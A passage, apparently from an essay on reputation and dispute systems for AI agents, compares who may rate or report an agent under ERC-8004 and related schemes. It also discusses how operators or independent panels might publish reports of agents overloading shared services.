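| ERC-8004 | Anyone with an account | Post a reply beside the rating |
| ERC-8183 | The evaluator, if the job's terms cover it | Nothing further within the escrow program |
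| Automatic monitoring | Whoever runs the monitor | Not specified |
| Registration and liability | The service's operator, a victim or a regulator | Defend the case in court |
| Auctions | The operator that sells access | Complain under the operator's rules |
| AgentReputation | A verifier, if the job's standard covers it | Have a dispute or reversal added to the record |

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is the most open of these systems to ratings from third parties. In an older draft, an agent had to sign a permission before a customer could rate it. That would have kept out some false ratings, but it would also have excluded anyone the agent had harmed without doing business with them. The deployed version has no such requirement, so a user of a booking site that an agent has overloaded can rate that agent.

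Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a payment or a completed task. This would make false ratings harder to post, but it could again shut out third parties, as eBay did when it restricted ratings to the buyer and seller. A market could avoid this by accepting other evidence of harm to a commons, such as a signed extract from the service's log.

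The booking site's operator could post these reports itself. ERC-8004 already lets readers filter ratings by label and by reviewer, so buyers' agents could look for a "shared use" label and count only reports from operators they trust. The operator would still have to match an account on its site to an agent in the registry, and the agent's owner might have several of each. It would also need a reason to publish the reports instead of just blocking the agent. Other sites would benefit from the warning, so they might agree to exchange reports or share the cost.

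Such an operator would have considerable power over agents' ability to trade. It might accuse a competitor's agent unfairly or overlook offences by its best customers. Under ERC-8004, the accused can reply, but only the account that posted a rating can withdraw it, and even then the entry stays visible. An independent panel could examine the log and publish its own finding without the operator taking part in the decision, much as in Valencia's water court. Buyers' agents would then have to check for the panel's finding before refusing to trade.
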